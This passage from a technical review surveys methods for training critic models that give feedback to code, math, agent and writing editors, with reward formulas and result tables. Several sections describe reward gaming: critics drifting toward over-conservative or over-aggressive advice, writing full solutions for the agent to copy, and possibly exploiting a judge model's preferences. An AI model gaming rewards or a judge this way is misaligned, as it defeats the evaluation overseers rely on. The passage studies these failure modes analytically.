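The last step usually uses GRPO, the algorithm that also trained the J1 judges. It subtracts the group's average reward from each critique's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of a faulty program and only one leads to a version that passes every test. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the successful critique gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58. All four critiques concern the same draft and go to the same editor, so any difference in reward comes from the critiques or from chance. If all four revisions pass, or all four fail, every critique scores 0 and the draft doesn't help train the critic.

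An early version of this method produced comments on student essays. *Closing the Loop* (Nair, Tan and colleagues, 2024) collected 363 essays from an economics course, each with three peer reviews and the student's own revision, and used them to train language models as simulated students that revise essays. The critic then wrote several sets of comments on each essay, a simulated student revised the essay under each set, and GPT-4 scored the revisions. Training made the critic more likely to write the comments that led to the best revision and less likely to write those that led to the worst. Because a critic can learn the quirks of one simulated student, Nair and colleagues trained it with one and tested it mainly with another.

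The simulated students often ignored the comments. In a check of ten essays, real students made an average of 4.5 changes that followed the feedback and 1.4 that didn't. The simulated students made between 1.1 and 3.6 changes that followed it, depending on the settings, and up to 4.1 that didn't. The critic can therefore be rewarded for improvements that its critique didn't cause. GPT-4's scores were also rough, with a typical error of about 0.29 against the instructors' scores on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the square root of the mean squared error, 0.082, which Nair and colleagues consider low enough to make the scores reliable.

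### Critics trained with tests and answer keys

Scoring is more reliable when a program can check the revision. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic called CTRL on 18,820 competitive programming problems. Each critique contains an analysis of the code, suggested changes, and a verdict of correct or incorrect. Critique and revision repeat until the critic judges the code correct.

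Training has two stages. In the first, a model writes critiques given the test results, and the critic learns to write similar critiques from the code alone. In the second, the critic gets a reward of 1 if the editor's revision passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives the results on CodeContests, a set of difficult problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the editor. Figures are percentages of all programs.

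| Feedback for the editor | Correct after revision | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Untrained critic with test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Critic after the first stage | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic after both stages | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Critic after both stages, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |

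After both stages, the critic was as useful as an untrained critic that could see the test results. The second stage, which rewarded the revision, improved the critic's advice much more than its verdicts. Most of the improvement in that stage came from revisions breaking fewer correct programs. The verdicts improved almost entirely in the first stage. Their F1 score, which counts both missed faults and false alarms, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the first stage and only to 69.1 in the second.

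Xie and colleagues also give a simple model of repeated revision. Let p be the share of programs that are correct, c the chance that a correct program stays correct after a round, and w the chance that a round repairs a wrong one. The share after the next round is

p·c + (1 − p)·w,

and after many rounds it settles at w / (w + 1 − c). With their values for a strong critic, c = 0.9 and w = 0.3, the limit is 75%. With those for a weak critic, c = 0.7 and w = 0.15, it is 33%. A gate with perfect verdicts would never replace a correct program with a wrong one, so c would be 1 and the limit 100%.

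CTRL's first round corresponds to c = 0.89 and w = 0.05. If these rates had held, the share of correct programs would have reached 15.0% after two rounds and 17.8% after three. The actual figures were 14.2% and 15.2%. Later rounds repaired fewer programs, probably because earlier rounds had already fixed the easier faults.

A reward based only on the revision can even make some of a critic's verdicts worse. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, showed this with a model of three billion parameters that criticised answers to primary-school mathematics problems. They tried three rewards:

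- 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- The change in correctness from the first answer to the revision.
- 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one, and 0 if the revision is wrong.

The first two rewards made the critic too conservative, so it protected correct answers but did little to repair wrong ones. The third made it too aggressive, so its feedback led the editor to repair more wrong answers but also to spoil more correct ones. In all three cases, the critic became better at recognising either correct answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other kind.

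Either habit can increase the critic's reward. Suppose 70% of the first answers are right and the critic can't tell which. If it always advises a change, the editor repairs 40% of the wrong answers and keeps 60% of the right ones. Under the first reward, advising no change earns an average of 0.70 and advising a change earns 0.54, so training favours advising no change. Under the third reward, the averages are 0.14 and about 0.20, so training favours advising a change, even though this lowers accuracy from 70% to 54%. A critic that recognised the wrong answers and advised changing only those would raise accuracy to 82%.

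Xi and colleagues therefore first train the critic to judge the original answer, rewarding it for correct verdicts. In a second stage, they keep this reward and add one for a correct revision, plus a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report gains of 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.70% on others. The answer key is needed only in training, so the finished critic has to judge without it whether an answer needs to change.

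### Keeping the critic matched to the editor

A critic trained on one editor's mistakes may be less useful once the editor has improved. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ECHO, a method that trains a critic together with the agent it critiques. The agent attempts a task, such as finding a product in an online shop, and an outside program scores the attempt from 0 to 1. The critic receives the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques. The agent tries the task again using each critique, and training then updates both models.

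The critic's reward gives extra weight to improvements near the top of the scale. If the score rises from s₀ to s₁, the reward is

ln((1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1)).

A rise from 0.10 to 0.15 earns a reward of 0.05, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. The larger reward for improving high scores is meant to keep the critic looking for small faults in attempts that are already good. Replacing this reward with the plain difference in scores lowered results by 3.3 and 4.3 points on the two tasks that give partial scores.

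Across four types of task, ordinary GRPO raised the average score of a four-billion-parameter agent to 70.6, and ECHO raised it to 77.9. When Li and colleagues froze ECHO's critic, the average fell to 69.5, no better than ordinary GRPO. They report a loss of 9.25 points, but their results for the four tasks imply 8.3. The critic seems to have been frozen from the start of training, so this test doesn't distinguish a critic that has gone stale from one that was never trained.

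The way the critiques changed during training is better evidence that an improving agent needs different feedback. On the shopping task, another model classified the critiques by type. The share giving general guidance fell from 62% early in training to 9% late in training, while the share pointing to a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. Feedback used to revise text may need to change in a similar way, because a polished draft has different faults from a first attempt.

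*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) tests the match between critic and agent more directly. It describes Caddie, a critic with four billion parameters that advises an agent in the middle of a task instead of commenting on a finished draft. During training, the program stops the agent at a random step, Caddie writes 16 pieces of advice, and the agent continues separately with each one. The reward depends only on whether the agent completes the task.

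On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require evidence from several passages, this critic raised a small agent's success rate from 21.6% to 46.9%. The agent reached only 23.3% with the same critic before training, and 29.1% with Kimi K3, a much larger model without this training, as the critic. The trained critic also helped agents it had not been trained with. It raised Kimi K3's success rate from 38.6% to 51.0%, although Kimi K3 did worse with advice from an untrained copy of itself.

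Training the small agent directly, without a critic, raised its success rate to 49.7%, slightly more than adding the critic did. When Polezhaev and colleagues gave this improved agent the critic trained with the old version, the rate rose by only two points. A new critic trained with the improved agent raised it to 63.6%. But when the agent had to search Wikipedia instead of the supplied set of passages used in training, the old critic did about as well as the new one.

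Different agents may need opposite advice. On web research questions, the smaller agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence and benefited most from suggestions for further searches. A larger one tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and benefited most from advice to stop. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the agents chose when to ask for help.

Rewarding a critic for the final result can also teach it to solve the task itself instead of giving feedback. When Polezhaev and colleagues tried their method on mathematics, the critic increasingly wrote out full solutions for the agent to copy. If a hint leads to success 60% of the time and a complete, correct solution leads to success every time, training will favour the solution. The risk is smaller for tasks that require new information from searches or tools. In a text loop, the equivalent would be a critic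 that rewrites the whole artifact, which is the editor's job.

### Feedback on writing that no program can check

Tests and answer keys can't score a story or a research report. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained critics for both in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, but first asked what makes a critique useful. On 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing, they replaced a small critic with a larger one, keeping the draft and the editor the same. In a separate comparison, they used a larger editor with the same draft and critique. Model judges rated the critiques and how closely the editors followed them. The table gives the range of changes on a ten-point scale.

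| Change | Rating of the critique | How closely the editor followed it | Extra improvement in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic (five comparisons) | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger editor (four comparisons) | same critique | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

Larger critics wrote better-rated critiques, but these led to little extra improvement. A larger editor helped much more. This agrees with Singhal and colleagues' prompt experiments, in which upgrading the editor helped more than upgrading the judge, which also wrote the feedback.

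One reason is that a good critique can propose too much. For a story about martial arts and calligraphy, an eight-billion-parameter critic suggested a few separate changes, such as adding a former rival and expanding the mentor's role, and the editor made most of them. A critic four times as large proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. Its critique was rated higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the editor adopted only isolated pieces of it. The rating for following the advice was 3.50, compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic. Kim and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

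They concluded that a critic's reward should depend on what a particular editor can do with its advice. Their reward, called TAIScore, comes from gpt-oss-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters. This judge reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision together, and rates four things from 1 to 10:

- Whether the critique is accurate and specific and names an important fault that the editor can fix.
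- Whether the editor followed it.
- Whether the text improved in the respect that the critique was about.
- Whether the critique and the revision still fit the original task.

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's only reward. This score isn't calculated from the four ratings, but the judge writes them first, so they can influence it.

This is meant to avoid two kinds of misplaced credit. Rewarding only the revision's quality can credit a vague critique when the editor happens to improve the text anyway, while rewarding only the critique's quality can credit excellent advice that the editor is unable to follow. Kim and colleagues trained a critic with each of these simpler rewards for comparison.

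### Testing whether the content matters

In the most direct test, Qwen3-8B wrote the drafts and revised them once, and only the feedback varied between conditions. The first drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100 on WritingBench.

| Feedback | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Critique meant for a different text | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| No critique, only a request to improve the text | 73.30 | +0.97 |
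| The same general advice for every text | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| Untrained 120B critic | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| 8B critic rewarded for the quality of its critiques | 74.23 | +1.90 |
| 8B critic rewarded for the quality of the revision | 74.44 | +2.11 |
| 8B critic trained with TAIScore | 75.11 | +2.78 |

About a third of the gain with the trained critic would have come from a second attempt without a critique. The content of the critique accounts for the other 1.8 points. By the same measure, the untrained 120B critic's advice added only half a point. Critiques written for other texts did poorly even though they came from the same trained critic and had the same style, so the advice has to fit the text. Shuffling the explanations also removed the benefit in Lee and colleagues' molecule search, and the similar result here makes it less likely that theirs was specific to chemistry.

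The table doesn't include an untrained 8B critic, so it can't show exactly how much the training added. In the earlier comparison of critic sizes, the extra improvement from a larger critic was worth between 0.2 and 1.5 points out of 100, if the two scales convert directly. That is small compared with the effect of a larger editor, but not compared with the gains in this table.

Kim and colleagues also used the critiques to train the editor. For each task, the editor revised its draft, and the 120B judge compared the two versions without seeing the critique. If the judge preferred the revision, the pair could be used to train the editor to write more like the revision from the start. With critiques from the TAIScore critic, this training raised the editor's score from 72.33 to 75.96. Alternating between training the critic and the editor for three rounds, with the same total amount of data,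 raised it to 76.72. On a test of research reports, the share of expected key points covered rose from 71.9% to 75.2% when only the editor was trained on the critiques, and to 76.1% with alternating training.

Critiques from the untrained 120B model did nearly as well in this role, raising the editor's WritingBench score to 75.41. The trained critic led by 0.55 points, compared with 1.29 in the direct test. Its lead was probably smaller here because the judge removed the failed revisions before training.

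The match between critic and editor mattered here too. Critiques raised Qwen3-8B's score to 75.08 when the critic had trained with a smaller editor from the same family. When it had trained with a small Llama model instead, the score was 74.62. A much larger untrained critic achieved 75.41, so in this experiment the trained critic did better than the larger one only when it had trained with the same editor it was later used with. Caddie's advice transferred more easily to new agents, perhaps because almost any agent can use a suggestion to look for a missing fact.

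Three university students compared answers to 50 WritingBench tasks without knowing which system had written them. A result counted when at least two students agreed. The first system in each row is the one Kim and colleagues expected to win.

| Comparison | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor trained with the TAIScore critic, against the original editor | 42 | 5 | 3 |
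| Editor trained with the TAIScore critic, against the editor trained with the 120B critic | 35 | 7 | 7 |
| Critic and editor trained in turn, against the TAIScore critic alone | 36 | 8 | 5 |

The preferences are clear enough that chance is unlikely to explain them, even with so few tasks. They are also the best evidence that the method does more than raise scores from a model judge. But the students rated the final answers, not the critiques, and they didn't rate any research reports. Their ratings can't show whether the critic identifies real faults or how useful its advice would be over many rounds.

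### The judge behind the reward

TAIScore still needs a strong evaluator, because the 120B judge determines which critiques earn a reward and which revisions the editor learns from. If the judge favours ornate prose, the critic can learn to recommend it, and the judge will then rate the revision as better on the very point the critique raised. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in ECHO, where a flawed score could mislead both the critic and the agent.

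Moving the evaluator from the loop to the training stage still has advantages. The large judge is needed only during training, and the small critic works without it afterwards. The judge's task is also easier, because it can be based on the edits actually made, whereas choosing helpful advice requires predicting them. In the direct test, advice from the 120B model improved the text by 1.49 points, while advice from an 8B critic trained on that model's judgements improved it by 2.78. Judging thus seems to be easier than producing for critiques as well as for drawings, which is the gap Feedback Descent relies on.

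To check that the reward didn't depend on the quirks of one model, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, from a different company, rescore four critiques and their revisions for each of 200 tasks. They report that the two judges chose the same best candidate for 89.5% of the tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scores are whole numbers, so candidates can tie, and the judges counted as agreeing if they had any first-place candidate in common. Random choices would agree 25% of the time if there were no ties, but 83% of the time if each judge had two candidates tied for first place. Kim and colleagues don't say how common ties were.

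A more informative figure is how often the judges agreed on pairs of candidates where both had a clear preference, which was 77.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the judges were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would be right about 87% of the time. But if both were right on 55% of the pairs and both wrong on 23%, their average accuracy would be only 66%. Agreement alone can't show which case applies. Shared errors are a realistic possibility, because Zhou found that judges from three model families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

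The check also used Qwen3-8B as the critic, apparently before any training with TAIScore. The two judges might agree less often once a critic has learned to exploit the mistakes of one of them. A better test would be to rescore critiques from the end of training and have people judge whether each one described a real fault.

### Training the verdict and the explanation together

The ideal feedback model for Feedback Descent would be trained jointly to compare two versions and to write useful explanations, and would then be shown to work over many rounds of feedback and revision. Several of the critics described here meet some of these conditions, but none meets all of them.

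CTRL comes closest. Its critic gives a verdict and an explanation, and Xie and colleagues tested it over repeated revisions. But the critic judges a single program rather than comparing two, and the loop uses the verdict only to decide when to stop. The reinforcement learning stage rewards the revision but not the verdict. Critique-RL rewards both, but Xi and colleagues measure the result of a single revision.

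*ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two rewards more explicitly. The task is to decide whether a picture and its caption are sarcastic, as when "what a perfect day" accompanies a traffic jam in the rain. The critic reads another model's reasoning, scores it 0, 1 or 2, and writes feedback. It gains a point for scoring a correct answer 2 or a wrong one 0, and loses a point for scoring a correct answer 0 or a wrong one 2. It gains another point if its feedback leads the other model to correct a wrong answer, and loses one if the feedback spoils a correct answer. Feedback that does neither earns nothing, so the reward doesn't encourage unnecessary advice. A reward like this could be adapted to comparing two drafts, but *ProCrit* again allows only one revision.

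*CriticGen* trains on examples instead of rewards. Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write more than a million examples, each with a score, a reason for the score, a suggestion and an improved answer, and trained smaller models to produce all four. One of these models improved 73.2% of answers and made 6.7% worse, as judged by GPT-5, which had also written the training examples. The same model had improved 69.5% of answers before this training, so the gain was modest.

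An ablation in *CriticGen* gives some support for training these skills together. The version trained on all four parts improved 73.5% of answers, compared with 60.5% when the training data left out the reasons, 61.6% when it left out the suggestions, and 62.4% when it contained only the improved answers. Learning to explain a score and plan a change seems to help a model revise. But this model writes the revision itself, so the result doesn't show that its explanations would help a separate editor.

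Li and colleagues leave to future work the training of a single model that both scores and criticises. A long loop of revisions would test such a model harder than a single revision. Lee and colleagues ran their loop for 1,000 rounds on molecules, while CTRL's published results on CodeContests cover three. ECHO's critiques became more precise as the agent improved, so a feedback model trained only on first drafts might give little useful feedback on a polished one. Its training would have to include drafts from late in the search.
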